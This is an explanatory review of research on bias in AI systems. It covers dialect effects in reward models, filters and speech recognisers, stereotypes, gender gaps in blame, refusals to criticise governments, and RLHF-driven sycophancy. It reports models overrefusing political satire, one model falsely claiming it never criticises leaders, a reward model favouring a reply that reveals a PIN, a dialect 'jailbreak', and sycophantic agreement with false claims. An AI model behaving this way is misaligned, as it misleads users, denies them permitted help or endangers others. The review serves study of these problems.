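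Better filters would solve only part of the problem, because the web has few transcripts of everyday conversation in the dialect. Most of the filters were more likely to keep such transcripts than tweets or song lyrics. About 12% of the dialect documents in C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Annotators thought that 51% of the texts in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. A model trained on this text may learn a poor imitation of how speakers of the dialect talk.

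### Reward models and filters

Reward models, which score replies during post-training, are somewhat less accurate on African American English. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rules to translate the prompts and replies into the dialect. They then checked whether 17 reward models still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

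In one case, a reward model preferred a refusal when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN and the text was in standard English. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave the PIN as 1234.

The reward models also gave translated replies lower scores than the originals, but this is weaker evidence of bias against the dialect. Speakers had rated one of the translation methods as only moderately natural, so the lower scores may reflect awkward wording. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly favoured standard English and nine favoured the dialect. Those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is conclusive.

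All 17 models preferred a standard English reply even when the user's prompt was in the dialect. This preference may do little harm if speakers of the dialect often share it. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because no user benefits when a reward model picks the worse reply.

Filters can fail speakers of a dialect by blocking harmless messages or by letting harmful ones through. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that some classifiers are up to twice as likely to label a text offensive when it is in African American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found both kinds of failure in the text filters of image generators. One filter flagged harmless prompts in the dialect too often, while another missed harmful content written in the dialect's grammar.

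Slurs are an especially hard case because members of the targeted group may use them among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation systems on a collection in which about 59% of the slurs were reclaimed in this way. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than a program that labeled every slur as reclaimed, and both needed additional steering.

Measuring a filter's fairness only by the harmless messages it blocks can be misleading. A filter that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it. Speakers of that language then rarely have harmless messages blocked, but they also get little protection. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated by this measure.

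### Speech recognition

In a voice system, unequal treatment by dialect can begin in the speech recogniser. Recognisers are usually judged by their word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, quotes their finding that the gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases. Differences in vocabulary and grammar therefore could not explain the gap, which the researchers attributed to the part of the recogniser that interprets sounds.

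A smaller test by Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, also kept the words the same. On four commercial recognisers as they were in 2022, the average error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. However, each group had only four speakers, and one recogniser did equally well on both groups.

Newer recognisers make far fewer errors, but whether they are fairer depends on how one measures the gap. The table uses error rates from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026).

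| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR has the highest ratio in the table, at three errors for Black speakers to every one for white speakers. Whisper-large-v3's error rates for the two groups are almost equal, but both are higher than Qwen3-ASR's, so a developer who compared only the ratios would choose the less accurate recogniser.

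*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined which features of the dialect cause errors by running 10,036 recorded utterances from 223 speakers through five open speech recognisers. It compared the omission of "is" or "are" with the shortening of final consonants, as when "test" becomes "tes'". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the shortened consonant, which mostly affected the word that contained it. When both occurred, their effects added up, with no clear sign that one made the other worse.

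The effect of shortened consonants may be larger than the study reported. A program classified the speakers' consonants as shortened or full, and its labels matched one human annotator's in 64% of cases and another's in only 41%. The two annotators agreed in 60% of cases. Classification errors tend to make a real difference between shortened and full pronunciations look smaller.

Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each dialect feature did not consistently shrink. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for other accents, such as Vietnamese and Irish English. They tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. The gap between a standard accent and the worst-served one narrowed significantly over time on only two of the datasets.

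Developers' tests may be partly to blame for speech recognisers' unequal performance across accents. Of the 61 evaluations developers reported for these systems, only 12 accounted for differences in accent. A new recogniser can therefore get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing. Training data also matter. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that selecting training speech by dialect reduced one recogniser's relative disparity by 38.9%.

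### How models judge people by their dialect

Dialect can affect how a system describes a writer, even when the system interprets every word correctly. The starting point for this research is a 2024 paper by Hofmann and colleagues, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models tweets in African American English or standard English and measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with particular adjectives. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty". When the prompt mentioned African Americans directly, the associations were more positive. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback removed the prejudice against the dialect.

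In early 2026, 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, still showed strong dialect bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 short texts in both standard English and African American English and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models called the African American English versions professional less often, by an average of 77 percentage points (range 15 to 99). The models were also 31 points less likely to call the writers of these versions hireable and 18 points less likely to call them intelligent.

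The result for professional tone is the largest but perhaps the least troubling. Many employers regard the dialect as unprofessional, and a model may answer "no" because it is predicting their opinion. That would still be harmful in a hiring tool, but it is different from misjudging the writer. The result for intelligence is harder to excuse this way, because grammar that follows a different dialect's rules is no evidence of low intelligence. The experiment's 144,402 answers all concern the same 35 pairs of texts, so the exact percentages might change with other texts.

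Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and sometimes opposite ones. Törnberg put different names into 211 short biographies. A name associated with Black people lowered the chance that a model called the person self-disciplined by 6 points on average, but raised the chance that it called them hireable by 3 points. The effect on hireability was positive in all 19 models. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models specifically against discrimination by name in hiring, since auditors often test for it. A company that tested its hiring tool only with names might conclude that the tool favoured Black applicants, even if the tool marked down anyone who wrote in the dialect.

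Dialect bias can get worse when a model compares two people directly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Most differences between the versions were small or moderate when the models rated the tweets separately, but they usually grew when the models saw both versions together.

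The researchers measured this growth partly with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3's bias grew by 52% on average. Cohen's d can rise just because the differences vary less, even if their average stays the same. That cannot fully explain the growth here, because the average size of the differences also rose. But the increase did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama, one of the three models, so it may not be general.

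Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, while Hofmann and colleagues had found more positive associations when they named the group. The two results are compatible. Developers have good reason to train models not to insult a group of people such as African Americans, but a label such as "African American Vernacular English" refers to a way of writing and may lead the model to judge the writing by the rules of standard English.

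### When the user says who they are

The models in those experiments rated texts rather than helping the people who wrote them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answer questions on science and common misconceptions after reading a short biography of the user. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), all three models were less accurate for users with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States, and withheld information from them more often. The questions were the same for everyone, and a less educated user may need a simpler explanation but not a different answer, so these differences can't be good adaptation.

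For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI gave ChatGPT the same requests from users with different names and used a language model to compare the replies. OpenAI found no difference in overall quality, and less than 1% of the differences between names reflected a harmful stereotype. This is good evidence about names, but Törnberg's results suggest that dialect can have much larger effects.

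Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with dialect in one experiment. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Three versions of the prompt described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. The other three had no biography, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

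Saying that the user was Black rather than white raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Refusals were much rarer in all three dialects without a biography. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets around the model's safeguards.

The counts support a more modest conclusion. Qwen refused nothing, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, 38 were outright. The other 1,705 were evasions, most of which asked the user to "provide the full prompt". That is an understandable response to half a sentence, and the user can still get help by sending another message. It is still unequal treatment, since Gemma often completed the same half-sentence for another user.

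The evasions also depended heavily on whether there was a biography at all. The rates below assume about 2,200 replies for each version.

| Version of the request | Evasive replies | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| User says they are Black | 630 | 29% |
| User says they are white or Singaporean (two versions together) | 848 | 19% |
| No biography, African American English | 116 | 5% |
| No biography, standard English | 95 | 4% |
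| No biography, Singaporean English | 16 | 1% |

Most of the increase appeared with any biography, and the Black user's biography raised the rate further. Compared with standard English, Singaporean English lowered the rate, but African American English did not. The experiment included no dangerous requests, so it does not show that either dialect would help a user obtain forbidden information.

The dialect versions were also artificial. Haq and Saldías added a few typical features to the instruction and left the rest in standard English. One version asks for a "quick lil' one-sentence response", which native speakers might not recognise as their own way of writing. The experiment shows how Gemma reacts to certain dialect markers, and a test with real speakers could give different results.

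The finding about biographies may matter more in practice because an assistant with memory may store a user's race from an earlier conversation, even though few people state it before asking a question. Haq and Saldías put the biographies in the model's background instructions, where many systems also put stored memories. If other models respond as Gemma did, a user who once mentioned being Black could get more evasive replies in later conversations without knowing why.

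### Two kinds of fairness in one filter

A developer who wants a filter to treat two groups equally has to say what should be equal. One standard, calibration, requires that a flag be equally likely to be correct for both groups and that an unflagged message be equally likely to be harmful. Another, equal error rates, requires that the filter block the same share of harmless messages from both groups and miss the same share of harmful ones. If one group sends harmful messages more often than the other, no filter that makes mistakes can meet both standards.

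Suppose each group sends 1,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful in group A and 125 in group B. The groups might differ because many people in group A use the assistant on a gaming site where insults are common. The filter in this table is calibrated, because 80% of flagged messages and 5% of unflagged messages are harmful in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 200 (160 harmful) | 100 (80 harmful) |
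| Unflagged messages | 800 (40 harmful) | 900 (45 harmful) |
| Harmless messages that the filter blocks | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| Harmful messages that the filter misses | 40 of 200 (20%) | 45 of 125 (36%) |

Harmless users in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have a message blocked. The filter also misses more of group B's harmful messages, so group B gets less protection.

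The developer could give group B the same error rates as group A. The filter would then catch 100 of group B's 125 harmful messages and block about 44 of its 875 harmless ones. But only about 70% of group B's flags would be correct, compared with 80% of group A's, so the filter would no longer be calibrated.

The conflict follows from Bayes' rule. Let h be the share of a group's messages that are harmful, t the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags. The odds that a flagged message is harmful are

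h/(1 − h) × t/f.

With equal error rates, t/f is 16 for both groups, but the odds are 4 to 1 in group A and about 2.3 to 1 in group B because h differs. Improving the filter reduces the conflict but does not remove it unless the filter becomes perfect.

The choice between calibration and equal error rates depends on what happens after the filter flags a message. If a flag leads to a warning or a suspended account, calibration matters because the same penalty should rest on equally strong evidence. If the filter only blocks the message, equal error rates may matter more, because each false flag blocks a harmless user's message. Equalising the error rates may require a different threshold for each group, and the system would then have to know or guess each user's group.

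Developers should be careful about using the conflict between calibration and equal error rates to defend a filter that flags one dialect more often. They know how many messages are harmful only from people's labels. If annotators mistake the dialect for rudeness, its speakers will seem to send more harmful messages than they do, so a filter can be perfectly calibrated to those labels and still be unfair. The conflict also doesn't arise in a matched-pair test, where both versions of each message have the same meaning. The share of harmful messages is then the same in both dialects, so a filter can be calibrated and have equal error rates at once.

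## Slanted content: stereotypes, defaults and missing viewpoints

Some slants affect every user, whatever their dialect or background. If an assistant leaves the same objection out of every answer, comparing the answers that different users get will not reveal the omission. Researchers have to compare the answers with an outside standard, and their findings depend on which standard they choose.

### Four standards for one answer

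Suppose 90% of the new cars sold in a country are electric, and an assistant recommends an electric car to 80% of the buyers who ask. Compared with what people actually buy, the assistant leans against electric cars by 10 points. Compared with an equal split between electric and petrol cars, it leans toward electric cars by 30 points. Someone who thinks nobody should buy a petrol car will find that it leans against electric cars by 20 points. And if an electric car is the cheaper and more practical choice for exactly the buyers who were recommended one, the assistant is unbiased when judged by the facts.

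No single standard for judging slant suits every question. Matching the population's views makes sense when a model simulates survey respondents, but not when it answers questions about vaccine safety. Even-handedness suits disputes about values, but produces false balance when the evidence is one-sided.

The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that, in almost every place tested, models recommend electric cars less often than people already buy them. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with surveys of people's environmental attitudes and found that the models were often more progressive. Both findings can be true, since the first study compares advice with purchases and the second compares stated attitudes.

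### How answers lose variety

Opinions that are rare in the training text have little influence on a language model, and criticism that censors or filters removed has none. Raters' preferences and developers' policies add further slants in post-training.

Training toward preferred replies can also make a model give a mildly preferred reply almost every time. In the usual method, developers maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward.

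Suppose a model is equally likely to propose two transport plans, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. A reward model fitted to these ratings scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained model proposes A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model proposes A 98% of the time. Users then rarely see the plan that 40% of raters preferred. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, so the example shows how narrowing can happen but not how large it is in any product.

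*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The models' answers varied less than the respondents' did. Preference training may have contributed, but the study does not isolate its effect, and a model that gives the most likely answer for each profile would also produce too little variety.

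Switching to another assistant may not reduce gender bias much. GenderBench, a set of tests for such bias, found that the models it evaluated behaved very similarly, so if one favoured a gender on some test, the others probably did too.

Some viewpoints are missing almost entirely. Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that researchers asked four chatbots about climate problems, and the answers favoured Western science and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. They also emphasised what governments should do and said little about businesses and investors. Such omissions are hard to notice in a single answer because each statement in it may be true.

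### Stereotypes and the length of reasoning

Psychologists measure people's automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words or faces as fast as they can, pressing the same key for two categories. They tend to be faster when the two categories sharing a key fit a common association, such as men with careers and women with family.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026), adapted the test for models that reason in writing before they answer. They told the model always to sort men under career and women under family, or the reverse, and then asked it to sort a name such as Steve. The instruction determines the right answer, so they compared how many tokens (words or word fragments) the model wrote before giving it under each instruction.

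In ten such tests, o3-mini wrote 53% more on average when the rule went against the common association. The difference was statistically significant in nine tests for o3-mini, in all ten for Qwen-3 8B, and in eight each for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. In all six tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote more when the rule fitted the stereotype.

The models also differed in what they refused. Claude refused 21% of the prompts, and 84% of its refusals came under the stereotypical rule. The o3-mini model refused 6%, and 85% of its refusals came under the rule that went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main comparison because refusals tend to be longer.

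All five models also wrote more when they had to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant. This suggests that the test picks up associations from the training text in general, including social prejudice. But Lee and Lai did not vary the training text, so the experiment does not prove where the associations come from. Claude's reversed results suggest that safety training can change the pattern, though the models differ in many other ways too.

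Longer reasoning is also an uncertain sign of effort. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models reason at excessive length when an immediate guess conflicts with their later reasoning. A stereotype could be such a guess, and the instruction would contradict it. The extra tokens would then be a sign of the stereotyped association, but not of a biased answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely affected performance, so some of the extra text may have no effect on the answer.

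### Whether implicit measures predict decisions

An association matters most if it affects what a model does for its users, and researchers disagree about how well these tests predict that. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) used a simpler test, in which a model matches names such as Julia and Ben with words such as "home" and "work". According to Lee and Lai, this line of work found that the matches correlated with biased decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, also found that stronger associations across ten models predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

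By contrast, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021) reached the conclusion in its title. It predates today's assistants, so it does not refute the newer results, but it is a reason not to assume that every association test predicts behaviour.

The effect of reasoning is also disputed. Apsel and Jones (2026) found in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that turning on reasoning lowered measured bias in some kinds of model, but Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

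On balance, I think the evidence suggests that word-matching tests have some predictive value. Token counts are a different measure, and Lee and Lai leave the effect of token counts on the quality of reasoning to future work. Even with a reliable correlation, a hospital could not work out how many of its patients would get a different decision. It would have to give the system matched patient records and compare the decisions.

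### Existing plans and new ones

Seth Wynes and other researchers at the University of Waterloo tested whether models favour whatever is already in place. They wrote more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy, and gave each one to at least six of 11 models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in force and 34% if it was new.

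ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on policy by presenting the same trade-off both ways. The chatbots should have answered consistently, and they clearly did not. Ending a plan can waste money already spent and upset people who relied on it, which might justify some difference in support, but probably not a doubling.

The format of the questions does not easily explain the gap either. PsyPost reports that models facing moral dilemmas have a systematic yes–no bias and prefer inaction even more than people do. A general leaning toward "no" would lower support for both old and new plans. But a preference for inaction could produce the gap, because continuing a plan usually takes less action than starting one.

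Advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear bias, so the models do not favour familiar options in everything. They recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were from Norway, where sales are very high, than to users from Canada, but in both countries the recommendations lagged behind actual sales. Training text from years when fewer people bought electric cars would have this effect, but the comparison does not establish this as the cause because it does not trace the advice back to particular texts.

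Wynes says that favouring the status quo may be good in other areas, such as proven medical advice, but that dealing with climate change requires changing it. This judgment depends on an ideal, and people who don't share that ideal can accept the 70% and 34% figures without seeing the slant as harmful.

### Blame in matched conflicts

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models judge men and women alike. It uses 1,298 conflicts written for the study, in which the user admits to bad behaviour, such as diverting money meant for the winter feed of a beehive business run with a partner. Each conflict had a version beginning "I am a man" and another beginning "I am a woman", so this is partly a test of whether models treat users unequally. Gemini 3 Pro graded the replies of ten models. The table shows how often it judged that a reply put all the blame on the user.

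| Model | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public disputes: man | Public disputes: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Across all ten models, the average gap was about 23 points for couples and 6 points for public disputes. Replies to men also contained more punitive words, and replies to women contained more sympathy.

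Gemini, the grader, was also one of the ten models, so it might have rated the same words as harsher when they were addressed to a man. Two checks make this unlikely to explain the result. GPT-5.4 as grader found a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who did not know the user's gender compared 200 pairs of replies, and their majority verdict matched Gemini's 76–83% of the time, depending on the measure.

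The cause of the larger gap for couples is unclear because every couple consisted of a man and a woman, so the partner's gender switched whenever the user's did. The models may have been harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. In public disputes, the other person's gender was unstated, so the smaller gap there reflects only the user's gender.

In a preprint from October 2026, researchers took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum and separately varied the gender of the person being judged and of the other person. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the results for four models. The odds of blame fell by 9–52% when the person being judged was a woman, and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 when the other person was. If the chance of blame would otherwise be 50%, the first change lowers it to between 32% and 48%, and the second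 raises it to between 73% and 90%. Gender changed only a minority of verdicts, since most disputes are less evenly balanced. Protectiveness toward women therefore probably explains much of the gap for couples.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Popular AI also mentions a study of controlled relationship scenarios in which men were assigned only 0.16 points more fault on a 0-to-7 scale.

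The gap in full blame was smaller for minor violence (19 points) than for invasion of privacy (26 points) or career sabotage (23 points), where physical strength matters little. The models did rate violence by men as more serious, which might be justified because a man's violence may put his partner in more physical danger. That danger would do little to justify the larger gaps for the other two acts.

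Si and colleagues also compared versions of a small Qwen3 model before and after post-training. The post-trained version often used more punitive language toward men while staying sympathetic toward women. This is evidence that post-training is a cause, but it comes from one small model and does not separate the influence of raters from that of example conversations or written policies. *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which models judged violence against women as much worse than violence against men. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that training for gender equity caused this.

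### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board is an independent body that rules on content disputes at Meta. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers gave ten models seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places and collected 13,524 replies. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities. The others were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

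The models refused 34% of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick for places with restrictive laws, and 14% for permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king. Its refusals sometimes included the false statement that it did not criticise any political leader. The Board estimates that restrictive laws multiply the odds of a refusal by 8.6, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the test covered only ten places (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27.1).

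The Board sent its requests from Australia, and therefore concludes that models spread foreign speech restrictions to free countries. But the prompts did not mention Australia, and the flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably treat a request about Saudi Arabia as coming from someone there, whom a flyer might endanger. This is a weaker defence of refusing limericks, which most models did less often.

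Laws can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of these requests about Taiwan but 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Differences in later training probably matter a lot. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places, while Gemini 3 Flash, from the same company, refused none. The Board leaves the causes open.

Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state-controlled media in training data and evidence that this material can affect answers about China. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the same research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments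 had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

Censorship can also affect models through their developers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found substantially higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in others. In the Board's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 35% of the requests to criticise restrictive governments, compared with 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all 60 opinions DeepSeek gave about the Chinese authorities were favourable, so counting refusals alone would have missed its strongest slant.

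### Measuring political even-handedness

Regulators now have a practical interest in whether anyone can measure political slant. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 about companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions".

Researchers can measure whether a model treats two requests alike, as the Board did, but the result can mislead. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests to criticise permissive governments and 24% of requests to criticise restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none of either. Both models look even-handed if judged only by the gap between these rates, but so would a model that refused everything. A useful measure therefore has to include how often the model helps as well as the gap.

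Deciding which requests should get the same treatment is harder. Rozado (2026) describes a similar dilemma about fairness between groups, which measurement cannot settle. Some people want identical treatment, while others want different treatment to make outcomes more equal.

Llama 4 Maverick, for example, supported some of the permissive governments and none of the restrictive ones, usually citing human rights. It is slanted if the standard is neutrality between governments, but it may be giving the right answers if the standard is respect for human rights. Its advice on protest suggests the opposite slant, because it was more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. Across all the models, 57% of the replies that advised against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. A researcher who counted every "no" as support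 for the government would mistake many of these warnings for political approval.

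## Why systems agree with their users

Sycophancy means affirming a user's stated or implied view or conduct when accuracy or sound judgment calls for disagreement. An assistant can be biased in this way and still favour neither side of a dispute overall, because it may lean toward whichever side each user is on. For example, if it tells each of two quarrelling neighbours that the other is entirely to blame, at least one of those replies is sycophantic.

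### What counts as sycophancy

An assistant can be courteous and still disagree. It can praise the clear writing in a business plan and then explain why the business will lose money. It can also help a user paint a kitchen orange without objecting, because the color is a matter of taste. But *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that models trained to be warmer can become more likely to go along with a user's wrong answer.

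Sycophancy is hard to distinguish from a justified change of mind, because a user's disagreement is evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The user backs the other answer, and such users are right 80% of the time. The odds that the model's answer is right fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of about 37%, so it should switch. If its answer had started with a 95% chance of being right, the odds would still be 19:4 in its favour, and switching would be sycophantic. A bare "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence than a stated answer and should rarely change the model's answer.

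Researchers have not settled on one definition of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a survey of experts that calls it a "fragmented construct". According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some studies count agreeing with false claims as sycophancy, and others count endorsing users' actions, supporting their politics, or failing to question how they describe a situation.

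The *Nature* study separates sycophancy from ordinary error on factual questions by asking each question with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that the model gets wrong both times cancel out, leaving the errors that appear only when the user suggests a wrong answer.

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five chatbots, all now old, 333 opinions adapted from tweets. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. This could be sycophancy, but the count alone is not enough to tell, because a chatbot with fixed opinions would also agree often if most of the tweets happened to match them.

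A user who is partly right is a useful test of the definition of sycophancy. Suppose a woman borrows her brother's car without asking, and he retaliates by reading her private messages aloud at a family dinner. He tells an assistant that she deserved it. He is right that she should have asked but wrong about the messages, so a good reply agrees with him on one point and disagrees on the other. A reply that supports him about the car and doesn't mention the messages is sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true, because he wanted approval for both. The definition therefore works only if graders can apply it to each claim separately instead of marking the whole reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

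### From comparisons to agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain mathematically how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of post-training that uses a reward model, can make a model more sycophantic. They look at how often replies agree with a false belief that the user signals in the prompt.

If people prefer one reply to another with probability q, the reward model learns to score the first reply higher by ln(q/(1 − q)). If people choose an agreeing reply over a correction 73% of the time, the agreeing reply therefore receives about one more unit of reward.

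Training then reweights the replies of the base model (the model before this training), as in the example of the two transport plans. In the ideal case, it multiplies each reply's probability by e^(s·r), where r is the reply's reward and s is the strength of the optimisation, which replaces 1/β. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose 30% of the base model's replies agree with a false claim and the rest correct it. Suppose also that each agreeing reply gets one extra unit of reward and that s is 1. The weight of agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.3·e, or about 0.82, while the weight of correction stays at 0.7, so agreement makes up 0.82/1.52 of the total, or about 54%. That share would be 76% with s at 2 and 90% with s at 3.

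Real rewards vary within each group of replies. Let m₁ be the average of e^(s·r) over the agreeing replies, m₀ the average over the correcting ones, and p the share of agreement in the base model. Training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Agreement grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, that is, when agreement goes with higher reward. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base model almost never agrees with the claim, so agreement then grows slowly. If agreement starts at 1% instead of 30%, the same extra unit of reward raises it only to 2.7%.

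The two groups' average rewards determine which group gains share under weak optimisation, but a few very high rewards can decide the outcome when optimisation is strong. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of the agreeing replies score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.3, and with s at 0.1 its share falls to just below 30%. With s at 1, its share rises to 43% because the few agreeing replies that score 3 become much more likely.

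Raters can also choose agreement in most comparisons even though the reward model gives it a lower reward on average. For example, suppose ten agreeing replies are each compared with the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Yet the average of ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of the time raters prefer a given agreeing reply, is slightly negative, so the agreeing replies have a lower average reward than the correction.

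### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/s)·ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the 30% example, λ is exactly one unit, which cancels the extra reward and brings agreement back from 54% to 30%. Many other changes to training could also hold agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this one keeps the model as close as possible to the normally trained one, and so should preserve most of what else it learned from the ratings.

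The penalty only keeps training from increasing the model's agreement with the false claim, so the model in the example still agrees 30% of the time, as it did before this training. Developers also need to know which claims are false and have a program that reliably detects agreement. If the program misses subtle endorsements, training may teach the model to endorse false claims subtly. If the program treats a true claim as false, training teaches the model to reject that claim.

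Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy in a system that generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one.

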